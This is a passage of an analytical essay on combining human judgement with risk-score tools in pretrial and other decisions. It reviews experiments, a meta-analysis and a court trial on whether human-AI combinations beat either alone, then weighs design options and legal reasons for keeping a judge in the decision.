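Earlier experiments had already found that people who see a risk score predict less accurately than the score alone. One was *Disparate Interactions* (2019), in which Green and Chen asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict defendants' behaviour before trial. Workers who saw the score were poor at judging how accurate they or the score had been. They also responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race, in ways that raised their risk predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white defendants, so two defendants with the same score may not be treated alike. However, the participants were lay people and had no private information about the defendants.

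In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, all of which appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone reports the effect as a Hedges' g of −0.23, which means that the combinations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. The site describes this as worse than either people or AI alone, which is a much stronger claim than the meta-analysis supports.

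The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content were more promising. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone and Almaatouq work, combinations were also most likely to succeed where people outperformed AI to begin with. One plausible reason is that a person who knows the task better than the AI can tell more easily when to ignore it. Combining a risk score with human judgement is therefore less likely to succeed, because the score supports a decision and usually predicts at least as well as the person reading it. But the average covers very different tasks, and the experiments are too old to include today's AI models.

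There is less evidence from real courtrooms. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a tool's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail, but the tool alone would have done worse than the judge. Angelova and colleagues' finding that judges' overrides usually lower accuracy may therefore not hold everywhere.

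### When nobody knows how good the tool is

The radiologists had seen figures on the AI's accuracy. People often lack such figures, for instance when an agency has just updated its tool or uses it on a new kind of case. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), Byun and Wilder ask whether a perfectly rational person could still be sure of benefiting from a prediction without them.

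They assume that the person knows how accurate her own predictions are and how closely they follow the AI's. She can easily learn the second by asking the AI about many cases and comparing its answers with her own. She also knows that the AI's predictions are positively related to the outcome, but not how strongly, which she could learn only by waiting for results.

If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or negatively correlated, she can guarantee an improvement. She works out what the AI would normally predict given her own estimate, then raises her estimate slightly if the AI's actual prediction is higher than that, or lowers it slightly if the prediction is lower. When errors are not positively correlated, the best weight on a second predictor is always positive, so a small enough adjustment in that direction must help, however weak the AI is.

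If a person's errors are positively correlated with the AI's, she may not know whether to move her estimate toward the AI's prediction or away from it. The best weight on that prediction can be positive, zero or negative, depending on how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder give the exact limit on shared error below which she can be sure of a gain. If 30% of the variance in her estimates is error, the covariance between her errors and the AI's must be less than 30% of the lowest covariance she considers possible between the AI's predictions and the truth. The more accurate she is, the lower this limit is.

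Byun and Wilder call this complementarity, but they guarantee only that she will do better than she would alone, not that she will beat the AI.

The study compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models to find out which situation people are likely to face. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963. In predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.216. The first figure needs some caution because the mean squared errors on ForecastBench were 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Something unusual about the questions or the scoring may have pushed both sets of errors in the same direction.

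Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors less like people's by changing its instructions. Asking it to predict and correct human mistakes raised the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.995. Asking it to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and to −0.338 for the social science experiments, the only case in which it became negative.

Even then, the benefit was small. For the social science experiments, adding the contrarian forecasts to the human ones reduced the mean squared error by about 6%, compared with about 3% for the model's ordinary forecasts. The contrarian forecasts of these experiments were less accurate than the ordinary ones. On ForecastBench, the reduction was less than 1%. A prompt can make a model disagree with people more often, but it gives the model no new information.

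### What an agency could change

An agency that wants to keep both the tool and the person can change the order in which the person sees information, what information each one uses, which cases each one decides, or the grounds on which the person may overrule the score.

The simplest change is to ask officers for their own estimate before they see the score. This keeps their check independent, so a disagreement over Daniel's 0.90 would still be visible. But it does not teach the officer how to combine her estimate with the score. Some of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment assessed every patient before they saw any AI predictions, and the evidence that radiologists neglect the overlap between their own information and the AI's comes partly from this group. Prediction is therefore more likely to improve if a tested formula combines the two figures than if the officer revises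 her own. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may respond strategically to such a formula. An officer who thinks it gives her estimate too little weight could write 0.10 when she means 0.30.

A second approach is to give the person and the tool different information. In the earlier example, the officer who neglected the overlap knew six of the tool's nine facts, and her error with the tool was 0.98 times her unaided error. If she knew only three of the nine, but still knew ten facts in total, it would fall to 0.83 times. Amin and colleagues suggest building tools to predict what people tend to miss, and separating what is new in a recommendation from what the person already knows. An agency could do the second today by listing the facts used to calculate each score next to it.

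Hiding facts from people to reduce the overlap is riskier. An officer who never sees Daniel's criminal record will make fewer of the tool's mistakes but more of her own. A judge generally cannot decide a case without reading the record. It seems better to give officers time to collect facts that the tool lacks, like the clinical histories that improved the radiologists' accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues' results favour giving each case to either the person or the tool. Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argue for separate roles in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Some of their proposals divide the work within a case. In one, described in AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, AI prepares the background from the patient's records and the radiologist then interprets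 the images.

Dividing cases between the tool and a person works only if someone can tell in advance which cases people judge better. For the radiologists, the AI's uncertainty was a good enough guide. Tan and colleagues found no such guide in the Broward County data. A court would also have to justify using a tool to decide some people's cases and a judge to decide others'. It could instead leave every decision to a judge and show the score only for certain defendants, but judges would soon learn what a missing score meant.

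The last option is to let officers overrule the score only because of a fact the tool does not use. An officer could cite Daniel's new job, but not his age or his three convictions, which the score already reflects. This rule is meant to prevent double counting, and it resembles Peng and colleagues' suggestion that one party should predict and the other correct only obvious errors. Officers would also record their reasons in writing, so the agency could later compare them with the outcomes.

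However, new information does not always improve a prediction. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and a rule like this would not prevent that mistake if the tool had no data on addresses. The agency would have to check which reasons improved predictions and remove those that didn't. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule, so the argument for it is based on the mistakes it should prevent.

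If accuracy is the only concern, the most promising arrangement is to have the officer record a judgement first, use a formula to combine it with the score, and allow overrides only for facts the tool does not include. This arrangement still needs to be tested on the agency's own cases, because the officer's judgement may not improve predictions enough to justify the time it takes.

### Reasons for human review that do not depend on accuracy

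A court may want a person to decide even if the tool predicts better. Daniel can tell a judge that the convictions in his file belong to someone else, or explain what happened in his own words. A judge can answer him, give reasons a higher court can review, and take responsibility for the result. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but not to make them the deciding factor.

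A prediction also doesn't determine what a judge should do. Two judges may agree that Daniel has a 60% risk of a new arrest but disagree about whether that justifies jail, since he would lose his job if detained and the likely offence may be minor. A more accurate score would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about values.

None of this requires the judge to change the risk estimate. A court could take the probability from the tool or a hybrid model, let the defendant challenge the facts behind it, and leave the judge to decide how much risk is acceptable. But the judge needs enough time to hear the defendant and real authority to decide against the tool's recommendation. If she approves every recommendation after a glance at the number, she is the decision-maker in name only.
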